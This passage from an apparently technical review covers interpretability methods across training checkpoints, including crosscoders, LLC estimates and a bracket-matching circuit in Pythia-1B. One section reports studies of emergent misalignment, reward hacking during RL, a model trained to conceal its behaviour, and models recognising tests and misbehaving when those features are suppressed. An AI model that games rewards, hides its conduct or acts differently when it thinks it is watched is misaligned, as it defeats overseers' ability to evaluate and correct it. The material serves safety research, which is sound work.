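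The roles of the heads were much more stable. In the John-and-Mary circuit, one group of heads detects the repeated name, and another uses this to direct the name-mover heads to the other name. At each step, the team measured what share of the effect came from the expected heads, out of all the heads that could have contributed. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It stayed stable once the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits differed slightly between model sizes. For example, the 160-million-parameter model's circuit didn't use the heads that detect duplicate tokens.

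A researcher could therefore use an early checkpoint of a small model to learn which roles to look for in a larger model, but not which attention heads will perform them at the end of training.

### The same phases without attention heads

Models can go through the same behavioural phases even when they are built from different components. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models, with 130 to 169 million parameters, for 4,000 steps on about 2.1 billion tokens. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary of the text, and RWKV is a modern recurrent network. Models with the same seed saw the same text at the same steps.

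Michaelov and colleagues compared the models' predictions at each of 73 checkpoints with n-gram probabilities, which depend only on the last n − 1 words. The predictions first matched single-word frequencies most closely, then the statistics of pairs, triples and longer sequences. Chang and colleagues had already seen this order in transformers. Michaelov and colleagues also found it in Mamba and RWKV, and in public transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. From step 80 onwards, the word log-probabilities from their three kinds of model correlated at 0.93 or higher.

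This is further evidence that the data largely determine the order in which models learn. It also shows that knowing when a behaviour appears reveals little about where in the model it is produced. Mamba has no attention heads, so its version of a phase can't be produced by the same set of components as in a transformer. A match with n-gram statistics also doesn't show that a model computes them, since Michaelov and colleagues compared only predictions and did not look for circuits.

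### Choosing checkpoints for a crosscoder

Comparing the internal features of several checkpoints takes enough compute that researchers have reason to choose the checkpoints carefully. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint produces separate lists of features, with no simple way to match them. A crosscoder learns one shared list for several checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders to study how models learn subject-verb agreement.

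For each token, the crosscoder combines the vectors x_c from all the checkpoints into one list of feature activations f, then uses that list to reconstruct each vector:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

reconstruction of x_c = D_c f + b_c

Here E_c and D_c are matrices that the crosscoder learns for checkpoint c, b and b_c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

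Σ_c ‖x_c − reconstruction of x_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖D_c,i‖

where D_c,i is the direction that feature i adds to the vector at checkpoint c. The second term penalises active features, so the crosscoder uses few of them for each token. If only the later of two checkpoints has a feature, the penalty pushes its direction towards zero at the earlier one.

To choose checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues plotted accuracy on BLiMP's agreement tasks over training, and the similarity between the middle-layer vectors of each pair of checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, and the vectors changed substantially over the same period. A smaller change occurred at 1 billion tokens, perhaps because the model learned irregular plurals before it learned to handle sentences with a distracting clause. They chose these three checkpoints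 and the final one, which they label 286 billion tokens. At two million tokens per step, these are steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000.

They estimate that a crosscoder takes about 6 hours to train on an A100 GPU for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. Training one on every pair and every triple of the four chosen checkpoints would take 84 hours. Comparing each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints with the next would take about 918 hours. The measurements used to choose checkpoints add little time because they only require running the model.

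However, a researcher could have chosen nearly the same checkpoints without measuring anything. Four checkpoints spaced evenly in log time from step 1 to step 143,000 fall at about steps 1, 52, 2,700 and 143,000, close to three of the four that Bayazit and colleagues chose. They didn't test such a schedule, so it's unclear how much detecting the transition helped. The clearest contribution of detecting it was the checkpoint at step 512.

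To see when each feature mattered, they estimated its indirect effect, which is how far setting the feature to zero would shift the model's preference from the right verb to the wrong one. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total over all the checkpoints. A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and so would one with effects ten times as large. They avoided features with negligible effects by labelling only the ten with the largest effects at each checkpoint. Some of the scores for Pythia-1B were:

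| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features often responded to particular tokens, and later ones to broader grammatical classes. Many important features were specific to either the 4-billion-token checkpoint or the final one, although accuracy barely changed between them. A researcher who stopped examining checkpoints when accuracy levelled off would have missed the last 98.6% of training and explained the finished model partly with features it no longer used. Bayazit and colleagues found a similar pattern in BLOOM, a multilingual model, whose accuracy was about the same at 55 billion and 341 billion tokens. By the later checkpoint, the features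 that mattered most for agreement overlapped much more between languages.

The transition helped Bayazit and colleagues choose checkpoints but not features. They used gradient-based approximations of indirect effects to narrow the crosscoder's 16,384 features to ten for manual labelling, and a researcher could rank a finished model's features in the same way. They also warn that the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions. For example, they had no checkpoints between 4 and 286 billion tokens, so they can't tell whether the preposition feature appeared suddenly. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) follows features throughout training rather than at a few chosen checkpoints.

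### LLC estimates up to 6.9 billion parameters

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the LLC of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters to find out whether models with a higher LLC are harder to compress. The study was not designed to find stages, but it shows that estimating LLC curves for large models is feasible.

One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU, so a curve through all 154 checkpoints would take about 540 hours. Each estimate used 400 sampling steps on batches of 32 texts of 2,048 tokens, or about 26 million tokens. The whole curve would process about 4 billion tokens, 1.3% of the 300 billion used in training, so it would take little compute compared with training. But for Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, the curve took far more compute than training did.

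The estimates don't show whether the LLC can detect stages at this scale. Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, leaving out later ones because the original training runs appeared unstable after that point. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B was already above 90% on Bayazit and colleagues' agreement tasks, and induction heads had formed in most Pythia models.

Between those steps, the LLC rose smoothly in every model larger than 70 million parameters. Function-vector heads were developing gradually during this period, so the smooth curve isn't evidence that the LLC would miss a sudden change.

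The estimates may also differ considerably from the true LLCs. Urdshals and colleagues couldn't get stable estimates at the theoretically recommended temperature, and they report that the results depend on the temperature used. Their settings (nβ = 30, γ = 300) also keep the sampler very close to the checkpoint. A direction with curvature 0.1 would add only 0.005 to the estimate, about half as much as in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, so these curves may partly reflect curvature too.

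As an independent check, they compared the estimates with how coarsely they could round each model's parameters before the loss rose by 0.5. In theory, the number of bits needed per parameter is approximately

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of parameters and ε the allowed rise in loss. Over much of training, the number of distinct values needed per parameter rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is encouraging, but both quantities rise during training, and two steadily rising quantities can fit a line well even if they have little to do with each other. A stronger test would be whether they show the same plateaus and falls. If they do, researchers could look for stages by rounding parameters, which needs no sampling.

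### Fine-tuning that produces broad misalignment

Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers form after pretraining. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code sometimes starts giving harmful answers, such as fantasies of world domination, to questions about unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data. The models answered 168 prompts about other subjects eight times each, and 27–35% of their answers were misaligned.

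That study compares the models before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show when the misalignment appeared. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked at the training in between, using a very small adapter, a set of weights added to the model and trained while the original weights stay fixed. The direction the adapter learned changed sharply during a short period of training, which corresponded to a rapid rise in misaligned behaviour.

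Only the adapter changes here, so researchers already know where the new weights are. The timing of a transition is more useful for working out what those weights do, because researchers can compare the adapter just before and just after it. Some of the original model's unchanged components may carry out the behaviour once the adapter triggers it, but the timing doesn't identify them.

Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, found that the model's behaviour changed after the peak in the gradient norm, which had seemed to mark the transition. The gradient norm measures how steeply the loss changes with the parameters at each step. A developer who saved extra checkpoints only around the peak could miss the change in behaviour, even though the gradient norm is a convenient signal for timing checkpoints because training software often records it.

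Judging misalignment as pass or fail could also make a gradual change look sudden. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* includes a continuous measure of how much fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of a fixed misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. This relative log-likelihood rose for nine of ten validation pairs in each of the three models. The medical model wrote the answers, so the measure may suit that model best. Researchers could compute it at every checkpoint of a fine-tuning run and see whether it jumps when the judged behaviour does.

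Misalignment can also appear during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, models learned to reward hack, or get the reward for a task without doing it properly. As they learned to cheat on programming tasks, their misalignment also rose on tests unrelated to programming. The rate of cheating is fairly easy to measure during training, so a developer could save checkpoints more often once it starts to rise. Those checkpoints would cover the period when the wider misalignment forms, though researchers would still have to find the mechanism.

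Sometimes the training procedure itself provides the stage boundaries. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* examines a model that Anthropic trained to hide its behaviour. Hoffend had already found 43 features that distinguish answers in which the model conceals what it does from answers in which it confesses. Across three checkpoints from successive parts of training, the features associated with deflecting questions appeared only after the model had trained against attempts to make it confess, and not after it had trained to exploit rewards. This links the features to a particular part of training, but the stages did not help to find them, because Hoffend had identified them beforehand.

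### Stages in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning and shows how an agent can behave well in some situations before it has learned the intended goal. In the paper's experiment, a neural network controls a mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some training episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere.

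The theory replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one. As with the loss, the regret should fall from phase to phase while the LLC rises. In 25 training runs with the same settings, the average LLC estimates were:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 126 |
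| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is | 329 |

At each change of phase, the regret fell and the LLC rose quickly. When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse in phase 2 behaves as well as one in phase 3, so testing only those episodes would not reveal that the phase 2 mouse is heading for the corner. The regret over all episodes does reveal it, so the LLC wasn't needed to find these transitions. But in every run, the LLC also fell gradually late in phase 3 while the policy barely changed, which suggests that the network was finding a simpler way to represent the same behaviour.

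The sequence of phases also depended on the training settings, including the discount rate, which determines how much the agent prefers quick rewards. When that preference was weak and the cheese was less often in the corner, some or all runs skipped phase 2 and went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. A developer who relied on timings from an earlier run could therefore look for a phase that never happens. The experiments didn't trace any phase to particular parts of the network, though the paper suggests using refined LLCs to do this.

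### Snapshots in developers' system cards

At least one developer uses training snapshots to decide which internal features to inspect. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the testing of a model released in 2025, compares a snapshot from early in post-training with the finished model. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that it also worked on others. It then ranked features by how much their average activation changed between the two models on several sets of prompts, including tests designed to elicit misbehavior.

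The features' identification numbers go above a million, so a top-ten list for one set of prompts probably kept about 0.001% of them. Some of the listed features were of little interest, such as one for colons in structured data. But several were related to fake or fictional content, and these had become more active on the misbehaviour tests, which suggested that the model had become more likely to recognise the tests as artificial.

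The team selected four of these features and suppressed each one by pushing the model's internal vectors in the opposite direction. Without suppression, the model said it was being tested in over 80% of 100 scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the four features made it say so less often. So did suppressing ten other directions, which the team had found without comparing snapshots, for example by subtracting the model's activations on contrasting prompts. Suppressing some of the 14 directions led to misbehaviour in up to 8–9% of scenarios, whereas suppressing ten random features led to none.

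This is the clearest example of researchers using training snapshots to choose features in a large model and then testing those features causally. Ranking features by how much they changed between snapshots let the team find relevant directions without suspecting in advance that the model could recognise tests. Other methods also found relevant directions, but only because the team already had that suspicion. The team compared two snapshots, which can't show whether the features became active suddenly or gradually, so the comparison didn't detect a stage. Measuring the same four features at the snapshots in between would show which.

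Anthropic also used the early snapshot to test whether the features predicted misbehaviour when the model didn't mention being tested, because the finished model mentioned it too often to provide enough cases. In the snapshot, the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly, though better than chance.

They also used the difference between two models to make rare behaviours easier to see. A model's logits are the scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token. The method exaggerates how they have changed:

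amplified logits = final logits + α × (final logits − earlier logits)

If a token's logit rose from 1 to 2 during training, amplifying the change with α set to 1 raises it to 3. In the misbehaviour tests, the amplified model said more often that it was being tested, and often said so earlier in its answer. Amplification can reveal a tendency that training has strengthened, but it doesn't identify the components responsible.

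Comparing checkpoints doesn't always show clearly where to look for a mechanism. For Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, Anthropic inspected the ten features whose activation had increased most between several post-training checkpoints. On tests involving blackmail and sabotage, a feature for storytelling had become more active. The model may have increasingly treated the scenarios as fiction, but the team called the trend's significance unclear. In a separate analysis, they tracked selected features during reinforcement learning and saw no substantial increase in those for deception or recognising tests.

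Later system cards also report on internal features. According to *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts during post-training and monitored features for concepts such as reward hacking and deception. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic found that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Monitoring features throughout training can date a change more precisely than comparing two snapshots, but it can detect changes only in the features researchers chose to monitor.

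## A direct test in a one-billion-parameter model

To check whether the shape of a loss landscape points to the right components, researchers need a language model with a circuit they already know from other evidence. Ji and colleagues identified a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B using interventions alone. They also measured how sensitive the model's predictions are to each component's weights at all 154 checkpoints, and compared these measurements with the circuit.

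### The bracket circuit

The model reads a string of nested brackets of up to four types, and the team scores its predictions wherever the next token is a closing bracket. After "( [ ] {", for example, the correct prediction is "}". A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open. It adds each opening bracket to the top of the stack and removes the top bracket when it reaches a closing one. The bracket then on top determines which closing bracket can come next. The team therefore knew the exact contents of the stack at every token and could look for them inside the model.

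The 26 components of the circuit divide the work as follows:

| Job | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | The first layer's MLP block and all eight of its heads |
| Update the stack | The next five MLP blocks and three heads |
| Find the type of bracket to close | Five heads in later layers |
| Turn that type into a closing bracket | One MLP block |
| Adjust the final prediction | The last three MLP blocks |

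To test these roles, Ji and colleagues used one set of strings to find 24 directions in the model's internal vectors that encode the stack. They then removed those directions from the outputs of the eight components that update the stack while the model processed 384 new strings. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that these components carry information about the stack and that the model uses it.

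The circuit's exact membership is less certain. In a similar test of the components that write the answer, seven of the 15 were heads outside the 26. On strings with two types of bracket, a search that restored components one at a time recovered 80% of the finished model's preference for the right bracket with only 13 components. The list of 26 is a reasonable reference for the comparison, but another method could produce a different list.

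### Fisher information and the LLC

*Dead Directions* (2026) describes Fisher information as a measure of how sharply a model's predictions respond when its parameters move. Suppose we move a component's weights by u₁, u₂ and so on along independent directions. For small moves, the predictions change by approximately

K(u) ≈ ½(μ₁u₁² + μ₂u₂² + ...)

where μᵢ is the Fisher information in direction i. K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the loss that the changed model would add if tokens really followed the original model's probabilities. If μ is 4 in some direction, moving 0.1 along it changes the predictions by 0.02 nats.

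Fisher information is closely related to the Hessian, and the two are equal at parameter settings that fit the data perfectly. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) measures a model's effective dimension by counting the independent directions with nonzero curvature. Lau and colleagues call most machine-learning models singular because, at some parameter settings, some directions have no Fisher information.

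Ji and colleagues proved that a component's LLC is half the number of directions with nonzero Fisher information, as long as that number stays the same at nearby settings. If the number changes, the LLC can differ from half of it, as it does for the earlier loss w₁² + w₂⁴.

Adding up the earlier formula for a single direction gives the LLC estimate for the whole component:

estimate = ½ Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ), with s = nβ/γ

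When s is small, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace, which is the sum of all the μ's. When s is large, the estimate is roughly half the number of directions with μ above 1/s. Ji and colleagues call these constrained directions.

Estimates at different values of s can rank components in opposite orders. Suppose one component has a single direction with μ = 100, and another has 50 directions with μ = 1. The first has the higher estimate at s = 0.001 (0.045 against 0.025), but the second has the higher estimate at s = 1,000 (25 against 0.5). In Pythia-1B, the number of constrained directions also grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in s, up to s = 1,000,000, without levelling off, so any count depends on where researchers set the cut-off.

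### How far SGLD moves the weights

Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on five components and on the whole model, at four checkpoints, with two chains each. They used the standard settings of a public software library, including a localization strength γ of 100. After 160 steps at the smaller of two step sizes, the noise alone had moved each weight by about 0.04, and the typical chain's distance from the checkpoint was about three times the usual size of a weight. None of the 48 chains ended at weights that preserved the model's predictions. The LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, because the sampler had in effect fine-tuned the model on the test batch.

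The team had also run SGLD on every component at every checkpoint, with much weaker localization. When they checked those settings on the whole finished model, the average loss rose from 1.4 to 10.6 nats. A model that gave all 50,304 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8, so the sampler was exploring models that retained almost nothing from training.

Pulling the sampler back harder creates another problem. To keep the weights within about 5% of their usual size, γ has to be around 700,000. The loss then has almost no influence on where the sampler goes, so it is essentially sampling from the Bayesian prior, which is random noise around the checkpoint that doesn't depend on the loss landscape.

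When Cullen and colleagues re-estimated the LLC of one small trained network with different values of γ, the estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of γ. Urdshals and colleagues got estimates in the hundreds for Pythia models with millions to billions of parameters, and they describe these estimates as unrealistic. They used γ = 300 and an adaptive sampler that Ji and colleagues did not test, so it is unclear whether their samples strayed as far as those in Ji and colleagues' tests. The stages found in small transformers still stand, because other measurements confirmed them.

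### Staying where the predictions hold

Ji and colleagues' remedy was to decide in advance how far a draw may go:

1. They measured the change from the checkpoint's own predictions instead of the loss on the actual tokens. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, as the definition of the LLC requires.
2. They moved one component at a time, in random directions, by amounts proportional to the usual size of the weights in each matrix.
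3. They kept a draw only if the predictions changed by at most 0.02 nats, the loss by at most 0.1 nats and accuracy by at most two percentage points. No matrix could move by more than half its usual size.
4. They also computed how Fisher information is distributed across directions, for every component at every checkpoint. With the formula above, this gives the part of the estimate that comes from curvature at any s, without sampling.

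When the moves were 2.5% of a weight's usual size, every draw met the conditions for 99.96% of the component-checkpoint pairs tested. When the moves were 20%, that share fell to 52%.

Within these limits, nearly all of the estimate came from curvature, and at s = 10,000 everything else typically contributed about 0.03%. Hoogland and colleagues' reason for preferring the LLC to curvature applies to the true LLC, which describes a vanishingly small tolerance. At the scales Ji and colleagues could measure, computing the curvature would give a researcher nearly the same result.

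### Geometry and ablation in the finished model

At the final checkpoint, the team estimated each component's LLC using s = 10 and a Metropolis sampler, which rejects some proposed moves so that the draws follow the intended distribution. The estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a rank correlation of 0.997 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

Ranking the components by LLC estimate also gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of ablation, measured as how much the model's predictions change when a component's output is set to zero. The correlation was 0.64. Part of it comes from the difference between heads and MLP blocks, but the two measures also correlate within each group, at 0.51 for heads and 0.80 for MLP blocks.

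This agreement doesn't save any compute. Each LLC estimate required running the model on the whole test batch about 3,000 times, whereas an ablation requires one run. The Fisher trace gives nearly the same ranking from 32 random probes, but this still takes more compute than the ablation it approximates.

The match was much weaker on natural text containing brackets, at 0.16 over all components and −0.18 among the heads, so choosing heads by these LLC estimates would have worked slightly worse there than choosing at random. This comparison used only 177 closing brackets, against 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the team had not identified the circuit on natural text. But the ablation effects correlated at 0.67 between the two kinds of text.

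The results also depend on how the team scaled the changes to the weights. When they moved all weights by the same typical amount instead of in proportion to their usual size, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The team could compare the two methods only because they had the ablation results. A researcher searching for an unknown mechanism wouldn't have those results, and so wouldn't know which ranking to trust.

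### Following the changes through training

To guide a search by stages, a component's geometry should change when its role changes. Ji and colleagues therefore compared changes from one checkpoint to the next, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. They looked at the Fisher trace, the count of constrained directions at s = 1,000,000, and the "gain Fisher", which measures how sharply the predictions change when a component's output grows or shrinks slightly. The median correlations were:

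| Measure | With the component's own ablation effect | With the median ablation effect across the model | Own effect, circuit components | Own effect, other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The Fisher trace tracked a component's own ablation effect barely better than it tracked the typical component's, so it mostly reflected a trend shared by the whole model. It also tracked ablation effects almost as well for components outside the circuit as for those inside it. The trace could therefore help a researcher choose which checkpoints to examine, but it would be little help in choosing which components to examine there.

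A component's trace can change because other parts of the model change. The team built hybrid models that combined weights from neighbouring checkpoints in their sample. They attributed only 21% of the changes in the trace to the component's own weights, 35% to earlier parts of the model and 44% to later parts. Late in training the traces rose, almost entirely because the components' inputs changed. A researcher who looked for new structure wherever the trace had risen would, on average, have looked in the wrong place.

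The count of constrained directions is much more specific to its component, but it hardly tracked the circuit's components. Ji and colleagues explain that as these components became more important, the predictions became more sensitive along directions that were already constrained. The trace reflects this, but the number of constrained directions stays much the same. The count therefore worked worst for the components a search would be trying to find.

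The gain Fisher is specific and accurate, but it is nearly an ablation itself, since it changes the component's output by a fraction of a per cent instead of removing it. Its advantage over ablation is that researchers don't have to choose a replacement for the output. After the team controlled for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no relationship with ablation.

None of this solves the problem of redundant components. Changes in the summed Fisher traces of the eight first-layer heads correlated with changes in the sum of their individual ablation effects (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). Most of the redundancy was temporary. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads lowered the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80, while the drops from removing each head alone added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, these figures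 were 1.56 and 1.33, so single ablations understate the group's effect far less in the finished model.

The team also measured how pairs of components interact, using 43 pairs from the circuit and 43 matched control pairs. The measurement only weakly tracked the extra effect of removing both components, at about 0.15 for the circuit pairs and 0.05 for the controls.

### What a shortlist would catch

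With a rank correlation of 0.64, a shortlist could contain all of the components we want or none of them. Suppose we want the 26 components with the largest ablation effects, and we shortlist the top 29 by some other measure. If that measure ranks the top 63 components by ablation effect correctly and reverses the order of the other 81, the correlation is 0.64 and the shortlist contains all 26. The correlation is also 0.64 if the measure's only error is to swap the top 26 with the components ranked 60 to 85, but then the shortlist contains none of the 26.

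A head can also belong to the circuit even if ablating it alone has a small effect, as was true of the first-layer heads at step 32,000.

Ji and colleagues don't report how many of the 26 circuit components a shortlist would include, but their appendices give some indication. By the SGLD estimates, all eight first-layer heads rank among the top 23 of the 144 components in the finished model. The chance of eight randomly ranked components all placing that high is about one in eight million. But heads in the same layer probably score alike, which would make the result less surprising, and these estimates come from the sampler that had moved the weights much too far. The result also covers only one of the circuit's five jobs.

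The appendices also list the Fisher traces of the 26 circuit components and of seven others chosen at random. At the final checkpoint, all 12 listed MLP blocks have larger traces than any of the listed heads, so a shortlist by trace would start with MLP blocks. If we pair each of the 16 circuit heads with each of the five random heads, the circuit head has the larger trace in about two-thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance.

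Of the five random heads, one has a larger trace than 13 of the circuit's heads, and another has a larger trace than 11. If two-fifths of the 112 heads outside the circuit had traces this large, about 45 would rank above those 11 circuit heads, and a shortlist of 29 components would miss all 11. Five heads are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they give no reason to expect that a short list would contain the whole circuit.

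### A skill learned gradually and only in part

The study covers one model and one artificial task. The team repeated the main measurements for 33 components on a second batch of strings and got very similar results, so the findings are unlikely to be due to chance in which strings were chosen. A different model or circuit could still behave differently.

Pythia-1B also never fully masters the task. In the finished model, the correct closing bracket is the most probable token only 59.5% of the time. This is partly due to the scoring, because 77% of the errors are opening brackets, which are usually allowed too. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranks the right one first 86% of the time. But the skill developed gradually, with no sudden improvement for a stage detector to find.

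Some of the information involved may have appeared quickly. The team trained a linear probe to predict, from the model's internal vectors, how far back the last unclosed bracket was. The share of variation it explained rose from 0.23 at step 0 to 0.64 by step 2,000, and ended at 0.59. The SGLD estimates followed the overall trend in this share (0.46) but not its changes between consecutive checkpoints (0.02). Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart in this period to show whether there was a short transition.

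The heads responsible for the skill also changed during training. On strings with two types of bracket, removing head 4 in layer 7 (counting from zero) clearly hurt performance at step 1,000, while removing head 2 in the same layer made almost no difference. By the end of training, removing head 2 hurt performance and removing head 4 slightly improved it. As with the name-copying head in Pythia-160M, a shortlist of heads made when the skill first appeared would have been out of date by the end of training.

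Ji and colleagues compared geometry with ablation across all checkpoints. They did not divide training into stages or test whether examining only the checkpoints near a stage boundary would have found the circuit. Induction heads would suit that test better, because they form suddenly and researchers can identify them independently with the prefix-matching score. In Pythia, however, someone would first have to rerun training between steps 512 and 1,000 and save more checkpoints.
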